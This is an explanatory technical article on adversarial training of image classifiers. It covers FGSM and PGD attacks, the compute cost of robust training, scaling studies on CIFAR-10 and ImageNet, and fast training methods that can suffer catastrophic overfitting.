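# Adversarial training: what it costs and how it changes a model's behaviour

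## What adversarial retraining is and what it is compared with

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist inputs deliberately altered to make it err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the weakness it addresses in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that an image-recognition network labelled correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that a person could hardly notice. The network then labelled all the altered pictures they displayed as ostriches. They called such inputs adversarial examples and suggested training networks on them.

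Adversarial retraining produces an attack-resistant version of a model that already works. Here, the existing network is called the original model and the resistant one the retrained model. Retraining takes more computation than ordinary training because attacks have to be computed along the way. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a common set-up in which this multiplies the work per training step about ninefold. The retrained model also usually gets some inputs wrong that the original got right, and these errors are called negative flips. Most of the basic ideas come from image classifiers. With language models, the attacker changes words instead of pixels, and the added computation and side effects are different.

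### Classifier, attack and budget

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes used in much of this research, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers. The loss, written $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. It is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.30 if it is 10%.

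Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixel values, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss.

The attacker needs a limit, or he could replace the picture with another one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition. For an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$, an adversarial example is another valid image $z$ that the classifier assigns to a different class and whose distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$. This limit is called the perturbation budget. The most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and a typical budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker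 shift every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each image, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any alteration $\delta$ in $S$, the set the budget allows, can cause. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over the data, and training looks for the weights that minimize the average. If $S$ contains only the zero alteration, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

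Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between attacking a batch of images using the current weights and making an ordinary weight update on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues justify the update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for their networks, so the justification rests mainly on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

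For the attack itself, the cheap option is a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by the whole budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

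$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value that falls outside the budget back inside it. In training, PGD normally starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 7 steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. Seven years later, Bartoldson and colleagues used 10 steps of the same size.

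### Two steps by hand

A toy classifier with two input features and invented numbers shows the mechanics. Its score is $s = 2x_1 - 0.1x_2$, and it predicts class +1 when the score is positive. It gives class +1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so the loss on an input from that class is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose the input is (0.1, 0.6), its true class is +1, and the budget is 0.2. The score is 0.14, so the prediction is correct, with a loss of 0.63.

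The attacker must lower the score to raise the loss, so it lowers $x_1$, whose weight is positive, and raises $x_2$, whose weight is negative. FGSM changes both by the full budget and reaches (−0.1, 0.8), where the score is −0.28, the loss is 0.84, and the model's answer is wrong. PGD, started from the unaltered input with steps of 0.15, first reaches (−0.05, 0.75), where the score is −0.175. A second step would reach (−0.20, 0.90), which is 0.3 from the start in both inputs, so the projection moves it back to (−0.1, 0.8). The two attacks end at the same point because the gradient of a linear score has the same sign everywhere; Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for this kind of model. PGD takes extra steps because the gradient in a deep network changes direction as the picture changes.

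Training on the attacked input for one gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights from (2, −0.1) to about (1.94, 0.36). The attacked input now scores 0.09, so the classifier gets it right. But the second weight has changed sign, so an attacker who recomputes the attack within the same budget lowers $x_2$ instead of raising it. This produces (−0.1, 0.4), an input the classifier was not trained on, which scores −0.05 and is misclassified.

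With two inputs, the attacker needs a fairly large budget. In general, the attacker can lower a linear score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, so tiny changes to thousands of pixel values can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier of this type to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after FGSM with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range.

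Training on random noise protects a network much less than training on computed attacks of the same size, because most of the noise cancels out. In the same paper, a larger network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random shifts of plus or minus $\epsilon$ on each pixel, and 17.9% after training with FGSM.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

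Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, and it means little unless the attack and the budget are stated. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, the same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it.

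Many published defences have looked more robust than they were because they were tested with weak attacks. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that requires no tuning. It is a fixed set of four attacks (two self-adjusting versions of PGD, one other gradient-based attack, and one that needs only the model's outputs). They ran it on more than 50 published models. All but one had lower robust accuracy under a version of AutoAttack than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

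### Three practices with one name

The simplest method called retraining is to attack the original model once, add the altered images to the training set with their correct labels, and train again. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked a standard network with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small alteration that changes the answer, and added 50,000 attacked images to the 50,000 ordinary ones. The retrained network had a clean accuracy of 92.37%, the same figure they give for the original, and correctly classified 90.80% of a separate stored set of attacked test images. But when they ran the attack again on the retrained network, it succeeded 99% of the time, so the high accuracy on stored images did not mean that the network could resist a new attack.

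As in the toy example, the network had learned the old attacks, and the attacker computed new ones. The 99% is hard to interpret, though, because Thakur and colleagues state no size limit for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and an attack without a limit can beat almost any network by altering the picture more. Retraining may have forced the attack to make larger alterations without lowering that percentage. Their FGSM test does fix the budget, at 0.07 (about 18/255), and there retraining cut the success rate of fresh attacks from 92.82% to 44.72%. Yet the same network got 90.24% of the stored FGSM images right, so the stored set made it look far safer than it was. FGSM is also a weak test. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large-budget FGSM images overfit to them and had no resistance to PGD.

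Thakur and colleagues judge simple retraining more favourably than this, because the attacks that still worked after it use the retrained network's own gradients, and they consider such access a strong assumption about a real attacker. But an attacker without access can train a copy. Mądry and colleagues independently trained a copy of their network by the same adversarial method and computed 7-step PGD images on it. These images lowered the original network's accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% for an attack on the network's own weights and 86.0% for images computed on an ordinarily trained copy. The 86.0% figure resembles a result from a stored test set, and it overstates accuracy under direct attack by 36 points, even for a network that did learn to resist.

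The second practice starts from the original network's weights but computes new attacks at every training step. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way for 200 epochs (passes through the data), then fine-tuned it with PGD for only 10. They report a clean accuracy of 88.15% and a robust accuracy of 51.7% against 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 95.01% and 0.00% for an ordinary network and 87.25% and 45.84% for one trained with PGD from the start. The two comparison networks differ slightly in design from the fine-tuned one, and PGD is the only attack tested, so the lead over training from scratch is weaker evidence than it looks. The gain in robust accuracy over the ordinary network, however, is too large for the difference in design to explain.

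In the third practice, a new network is trained from random weights with fresh attacks throughout, as in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Only fine-tuning with fresh attacks and training from scratch with them are adversarial training in the sense of the min-max formula, where attacks are always computed against the current weights. Renewing the attacks dates from the start of the field, when Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and continuously replaced part of it.

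### What a difference from the original means

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, use "adversarial retraining" to mean further training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and compare each model with itself before retraining. Any change in the model's answers can therefore come from the additional training as well as from the attacks. On a set of traffic-sign pictures, retraining with PGD raised one network's F1 score on clean images from 0.880 to 0.990 (F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances missed signs against false alarms). As a check, they also retrained the network on images altered in the opposite direction to the one their method prescribes, and it reached 0.992. The choice of attack evidently explains little of that gain. A fairer baseline would be the original model after the same number of extra epochs on clean images.

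The result also depends on which network is used as the original. Jeddi and colleagues compared an ordinary 32-layer network with a 28-layer network that they had fine-tuned, so the fall from 95.01% to 88.15% is not strictly a change in the same network before and after fine-tuning.

When a network is fine-tuned for a new task, the starting network cannot serve as the baseline because it was never trained on that task. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) instead compare adversarial fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning from the same starting weights. They find that adversarial fine-tuning can fail almost completely. One widely used network, fine-tuned to recognise aircraft types with attacks at 4/255 from the first epoch, reached a clean accuracy of only 7.7%. It reached 73.8% when they started with unaltered images and gradually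 increased the perturbation size. Jeddi and colleagues succeeded with 10 epochs on a network already trained for its task, so their result does not necessarily apply to new tasks.

A network trained from scratch shares at most the original's design and data, and sometimes the data differ too. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If such a model disagrees with an older one about a picture, the attacks, the extra data and the new random start could each contribute. The gap between 64.2% and 50.0% in the copy experiment shows that two networks with the same design, data and training method still have partly different weak spots because of their random starts. A from-scratch comparison therefore needs a second ordinary network that differs from the original only in its random start. The disagreements between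 those two networks show how much change to expect without adversarial training.

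## Estimating the computing cost before training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack, which multiplies the computation per step by a factor that can be calculated in advance. Robust accuracy also improves with larger networks and many more training images, which further increase the computation needed for the full run.

### One training step

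A step of ordinary training has a forward pass, which runs a batch of images through the network to compute the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each step of a PGD attack also takes one forward and one backward pass, as does the weight update on the finished adversarial examples. With $K$ attack steps, each weight update therefore takes $K+1$ forward-backward passes instead of one. By this count, training with a 10-step attack takes 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

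That is too high, because the backward pass of an attack has less to do. In ordinary training, the backward pass computes two gradients at each layer: one with respect to the layer's inputs (the activations), which the layer below needs, and one with respect to the layer's weights. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so an ordinary step costs three units. An attack changes only the pixels and can skip the weight gradients, so each attack step costs two units. Adding an ordinary three-unit update gives

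$$\text{cost relative to ordinary training} = \frac{2K+3}{3}$$

For $K=10$ this is 23/3, or about 7.7. A program that computes weight gradients during the attack and then discards them still needs 11 times the computation of ordinary training.

Bartoldson and colleagues arrive at nine because they use a different loss, called TRADES:

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

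TRADES penalizes wrong answers on the clean image and any difference between the network's output $f(x)$ on that image and its output on the attacked one. The difference is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two penalties. The attack needs the clean output as a reference, which requires one extra forward pass (one unit). The update then needs a forward pass on both images (two units) and a full backward pass through both (four units). With 20 units for the ten attack steps, the total is 27, nine times the three units of ordinary training. For $K$ attack steps, the multiple is $(2K+7)/3$. An automatic operation counter also gave 27 units. Reusing the clean output would save one unit.

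| Attack steps $K$ | Simple count, $K+1$ | Without weight gradients, $(2K+3)/3$ | With TRADES, $(2K+7)/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 9.0 |

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) estimates that TRADES adds 8% to the compute with ten attack steps and 30% with one, while the formulas above give 17% and 80%. The paper's estimates are lower because it counts a full backward pass for every attack step, which makes the baseline larger, and mentions only one additional forward pass for TRADES.

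### Measured training times

Operation counts predict training time only if the hardware runs the attack as efficiently as the rest of training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, timed ordinary and otherwise identical adversarial training for two networks on two sets of small images. Adversarial training usually took three to four times as long.

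This is far below the table's values because they attacked only half of each batch. They used the PGD settings of Mądry and colleagues, with seven steps on CIFAR-10. An attacked image then takes 17 units of computation and a clean one takes three, for an average of ten, or 3.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The simple $K+1$ count would give 4.5 times, which is outside the measured range.

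One of their four combinations, the smaller network (VGG-11) on the larger images, took only 70% longer, and they do not explain why. Much of that network's training time may have gone to loading and preparing images, which an attack does not repeat. Anyone planning a long run can measure the slowdown beforehand by timing a hundred steps each of ordinary and adversarial training on the machine they will use.

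### From one step to a whole run

The cost of a run is

$$C = u \times F \times n$$

where $u$ is the number of units per image (3 for ordinary training, $2K+3$ or $2K+7$ for adversarial training), $F$ is the cost of one forward pass on one image, and $n$ is the number of images processed, counting repeats. The usual measure is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

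Most CIFAR-10 work uses WideResNets, a family of image networks named by depth and width. Debenedetti and colleagues give 10.5 billion FLOPs per forward pass for WideResNet-28-10, which has 36 million weights, and 77.6 billion for WideResNet-70-16, which has 266 million. Both come to about 292 FLOPs per weight. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate the FLOPs for a whole training run as $C \approx 7822\,N D$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of images processed. Dividing 7822 by their 27 units, each equal to one forward pass, gives 290 FLOPs per weight, which is within 1% of the first figure. Ordinary training of language models follows a similar rule, $6ND$, where $D$ counts pieces of text. The constant is much larger for a WideResNet because it applies each weight at many positions in the image. For the same reason, 7822 holds only for 32-by-32-pixel images, and doubling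 the height and width roughly quadruples it.

Training a WideResNet-28-10 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs means processing 5 million images. With TRADES and ten attack steps, this takes 27 × 10.5 billion × 5 million, or about $1.4\times10^{18}$ FLOPs. Ordinary training for the same number of epochs would take $1.6\times10^{17}$.

Converting this to GPU-hours requires a realistic GPU speed. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a 400-epoch run with ten-step TRADES that took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs, which date from 2017. They call the network "WideResNet-76-10", but this is not one of the sizes they list and is probably a misprint for 70-16. If so, the run needed $4.2\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, and each GPU performed about 7.6 trillion per second. If the name is correct, the network was less than half as large, so the GPUs were slower than this and the other V100-hour figures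 below should more than double.

| Run | Images processed | FLOPs | V100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary, 100 epochs | 5 million | $1.6\times10^{17}$ | 6 |
| The same with 10-step PGD | 5 million | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | 44 |
| The same with 10-step TRADES | 5 million | $1.4\times10^{18}$ | 52 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 10-step TRADES, 400 epochs | 20 million | $4.2\times10^{19}$ | 1,500 |
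| Best network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 500 million | $1.4\times10^{21}$ | 52,000 |

The attack makes TRADES take nine times as much compute as ordinary training. The network in the last row takes 1,000 times that amount, because it is ten times as large and processes a hundred times as many images. For anyone who wants the best published robustness, the size of the run therefore affects the compute needed more than the number of attack steps does.

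Training takes considerably fewer hours on newer GPUs. Bartoldson and colleagues convert FLOPs to time at a rate that implies an H100 performs about 420 trillion FLOPs per second, not far below its rated maximum. The last run would take about 940 GPU-hours at that speed, or about 2,800 at a third of it, which is more realistic.

The formula leaves out testing, which can take a lot of compute. A 40-step PGD test takes about 80 units per image, so running it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after every epoch would add about 60% to the compute for the TRADES run. Debenedetti and colleagues test on a subset during training and leave this testing out of their totals. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images even for its final test, and reports accuracies about half a point above the official ones. Lowering numerical precision also reduces compute, but it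 is riskier. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that attacks computed with 16-bit numbers are significantly weaker than those computed with 32-bit numbers, so a 16-bit test can make a network look more robust than it is.

Preparing extra training data also takes computing time. Debenedetti and colleagues leave out the computing time for generating synthetic images because it is small next to training time and many runs can share the images. But preparing data can take nearly as long as training, or longer, as in the experiments in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Robust training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, took about 10 A100 GPU-hours for a small version of CLIP and 576 for a large one. Writing captions for the photographs with another model took 480 GPU-hours.

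### How much robustness more computing buys

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours. They varied the network size, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and trained some networks with a million synthetic images. They then took the best network at each level of compute and fitted a curve:

$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

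The constant matches their data only if FLOPs are in some large unit that they do not state, but the exponent does not depend on the unit. An exponent of 0.01 means that ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, for example from 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95. They concluded that compute alone would not solve the problem.

However, their networks were not the best of their time. The most robust reached 60.14%. When they followed a recipe with a published result of 63.58%, they got 59.92% and could not find the reason for the gap. They also had no repeated runs, so they could not estimate the uncertainty.

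At about the same time, Bartoldson and colleagues carried out a larger scaling study, which shares one author with that of Debenedetti and colleagues. It comprises 238 training runs and more than $10^{22}$ FLOPs. For the fitted curves they trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and they also varied the quality of the images. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, which is zero for a perfect generator. Their generators ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. They tried three ways of fitting the results, which led to similar conclusions. With their fitted values put in, the most convenient one is

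$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

where $q$ is the FID and $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. A larger network shrinks the term with $N$, and more images shrink the term with $D$. Only better images shrink the last term. A separate fit converts the loss to robust accuracy, as $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$.

Their best network is a good check, since it was larger than any used for the fit and processed five times as many images. It has 366 million weights and processed 500 million images. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to 0.695 and give a predicted accuracy of 73.7%, compared with a measured AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71%. This match slightly overstates how good the prediction is, because accuracy under the PGD attack tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack,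 and because the training data also included real photographs.

The two exponents are almost equal, so the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. The previous best network, with 267 million weights and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for the number of images it had processed in training. Bartoldson and colleagues corrected the balance and matched its robustness with 20% fewer training FLOPs. With as many training FLOPs as the old network, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59%. They also calculate that halving the network from its optimal size and training it longer to compensate takes only about 10% more compute, which is worthwhile for a model that will process many images after training.

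Near the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, the fitted law implies that ten times the compute, divided sensibly between weights and images, would add about 2.4 points. This is more than the 1.4 points implied by the earlier curve of Debenedetti and colleagues, but still a small gain. The two curves differ more in the level of robustness at that point. Extending the earlier curve from about 60% at $4\times10^{19}$ FLOPs to $1.4\times10^{21}$ gives 62%, almost 12 points too low. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million different synthetic images instead of one million, and the images were better. A curve fitted to compute alone cannot account for such a change in the training recipe, although Debenedetti and colleagues found that synthetic data was one of the strongest influences on robustness.

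### The ceiling near 90%

With an unlimited network, unlimited images and a perfect generator, the remaining loss is 0.48, which means a robust accuracy of about 90%. With the best generator in the study, the remaining loss is 0.56 and the maximum robust accuracy is about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs even with unlimited real data. That is 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s, or 700 million times the compute used for their best network. The estimate extends a curve more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the runs used to fit it, so the exact power of ten is unreliable. The small gain expected from the next tenfold increase in compute is much better supported, and it rules out reaching 90% by scale alone.

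Their figure for human performance comes from a small test. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team labelled these images and the unaltered versions, and on average did 25% worse on the attacked ones. Their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly.

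The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed a recognizable object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

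Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than them, so the close agreement between 90.46% and the fitted ceiling may be partly luck. But the test shows that a budget of 8/255 sometimes lets the attacker change what a CIFAR-10 picture depicts. Robust accuracy on such images is not worth training for, since a network can only achieve it by giving a label that people would reject. The attacks used in training can cause the same problem. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks like a dog after ten steps of PGD, and suggest removing such images from training too.

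### The most robust networks in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by AutoAttack accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leaderboard's top results as 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. The newest network in its July 2026 list dates from 2024.

Both top results come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified networks that others had already trained. They measured the mean and spread of each internal channel over the training set, then replaced every value close to the mean with the mean itself. This removes small variations that an attacker can exploit. It requires one pass through the training data and a search for the best threshold, but no retraining. It raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%. The record still required about $1.4\times10^{21}$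 FLOPs, because that network had to be trained first. Some of the gain may disappear under a stronger test, because the replaced values pass no gradient back, which can hamper gradient-based attacks without making the network more robust.

On ImageNet, the same modification raised the Swin-L network from 59.56% to 62.12%. This is probably the robust Swin-L that *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes as trained for 300 epochs. ImageNet training often uses weaker attacks than CIFAR-10 training. For example, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) started from ordinary pre-trained weights and used two attack steps, which take only 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. If the Swin-L run used two or three steps, it took about $2\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, assuming 69 billion FLOPs per forward pass. By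 this estimate, the CIFAR-10 record took several times as much computation as the ImageNet one, despite its tiny images, because its network needs more computation per image and was trained with ten attack steps.

Bunzel's list does not include a stronger ImageNet result from 2024. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large network, ViT-g, on DataComp-1B, a collection of web images. They report an AutoAttack accuracy of 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record. The network processed 5.12 billion images at a reduced size of 84 by 84 pixels, then about 45 million at larger sizes, with two or three attack steps. If we assume a billion weights and two FLOPs per weight for each 14-by-14-pixel patch, training took roughly $3\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, about twice as many as the CIFAR-10 record.

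## Cheaper training methods and how to check that they worked

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) splits the computation in adversarial training into three factors: passes through the network per image, images per epoch, and epochs. Faster methods reduce one of these, or run the attack on only some of the images or in only some of the epochs. Reducing the passes per image can save the most computation, but it can also leave the network with no robustness while the training loss looks normal.

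### Fewer passes per image

The backward pass of an ordinary weight update already does almost all the arithmetic needed for the gradient with respect to the pixels. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use the same pass for both purposes:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation $\delta$, which is zero at the start of training.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
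3. Update the weights. Then move every value of $\delta$ by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch until it has had $m$ updates. Then take the next batch and start from the perturbation left over from the last one.

The method divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of weight updates the same. With $m=8$, the network trains on each image eight times in a row but goes through the dataset an eighth as many times.

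On CIFAR-10, training this way with $m=8$ took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for training with 7-step PGD. Clean accuracy was 85.96%, compared with 87.25% for PGD training. Under 20-step PGD with ten restarts (the attack starts from ten random points and succeeds if any one of them works), robust accuracy was 46.33%, compared with 45.53% for PGD training. With $m=2$, robust accuracy was only about 34%. With $m=10$, it was no better than with $m=8$, and clean accuracy fell by another two points.

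Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to FGSM and changed where it starts:

1. Draw a random $\delta$, with each value between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the pixel gradient at $x+\delta$ and move every value of $\delta$ by $\alpha = 1.25\,\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip $\delta$ to the budget and update the weights on $x+\delta$.

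This method takes two forward-backward passes per update, or 1.7 times the computation of ordinary training if the attack skips the weight gradients. On CIFAR-10 it reached 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes. On the same hardware, a full run of the public code from Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes and gave similar robustness.

Most of that difference comes from Wong and colleagues' other changes, which were a smaller network, 16-bit arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once over a few epochs. With the same changes, 7-step PGD and free training each reached 45% in about 17.5 minutes, so the single-step attack itself made training 2.8 times faster.

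"Fast is better than free" describes single-step training as just as effective as PGD training, but it was less robust in the paper's longer runs. After 30 epochs and 12 minutes, single-step training reached 83.81% clean accuracy and 46.06% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. PGD training reached 82.46% and 50.69% after 40 epochs and 69 minutes. On ImageNet, the paper compared single-step training only with free training. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, single-step training took 12 hours instead of 52, but clean accuracy was five points lower (55.45% against 60.42%) and robust accuracy was about one point lower.

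### Catastrophic overfitting

When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from the unaltered image instead of a random point, the trained network had a clean accuracy of 85.18% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Training failed in the same way with a random start and a step of 16/255. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. During training, the network suddenly stops being robust to PGD but remains robust to the single-step attack.

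*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 in which the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone who measured only that would have thought the network had become twice as robust.

FGSM finds the worst alteration if the gradient points the same way everywhere within the budget, as in the toy classifier with a linear score. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. Gradient alignment is high in a freshly initialized network, so FGSM works well early in training. During the collapse, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The weight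 updates lower the loss only at the point FGSM reaches, and a strongly curved loss can be low there and high elsewhere within the budget. Once the network has such a loss, FGSM no longer produces useful adversarial examples, and training continues much as if there were no attack.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure with a single layer of four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One of the filters had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the failure in deep networks.

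Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disagree with Wong and colleagues about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it let the network train on changes of all sizes within the budget, not only on those that alter every pixel by the full amount. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD but pushed every pixel change to the full budget before the weight update. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety in the size of the changes made no difference.

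Their own explanation is that the random start makes the alteration smaller, because the step partly cancels the random shift and clipping cuts off the excess. The root-mean-square change per pixel value is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

which gives 7.1/255 for a step of 10/255 and a budget of 8/255. Plain FGSM changes every value by 8/255. A shorter step leaves less room for the gradient to change direction. They confirmed this by training with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255, which gave a robust accuracy of 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full step, all with early stopping.

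A random start therefore only raises the perturbation budget at which training collapses. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger budgets. On ImageNet, however, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse batch by batch and found that it took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Between two saved copies of the network 100 batches apart, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this path, PGD accuracy lost 69 to 77% of its value but the training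 loss changed by at most 7.5%, so the loss gradient does almost nothing to push the weights back toward the robust average.

The training loss may be less flat than a 7.5% change makes it look. The recipe spreads 40% of each label's probability over all ten classes, so even a perfect network has a loss of about 1.44, and a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change is about a sixth of the range between those two values.

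### Ways to prevent the collapse

*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by how they work. Some add randomness. N-FGSM, for example, draws the random start from a range wider than the budget. Others adjust the step size during training, for instance based on how similar the starting noise is to the gradient direction.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead add a penalty to the training loss, which they call GradAlign:

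$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a random shift within the budget. The penalty is zero when both gradients point the same way, so it keeps the loss close to linear, the case in which FGSM is exact. It prevented the collapse even at a budget of 32/255. But the weight update has to differentiate through a gradient, which made training take three times as long as with plain FGSM and removed most of the speed advantage over PGD.

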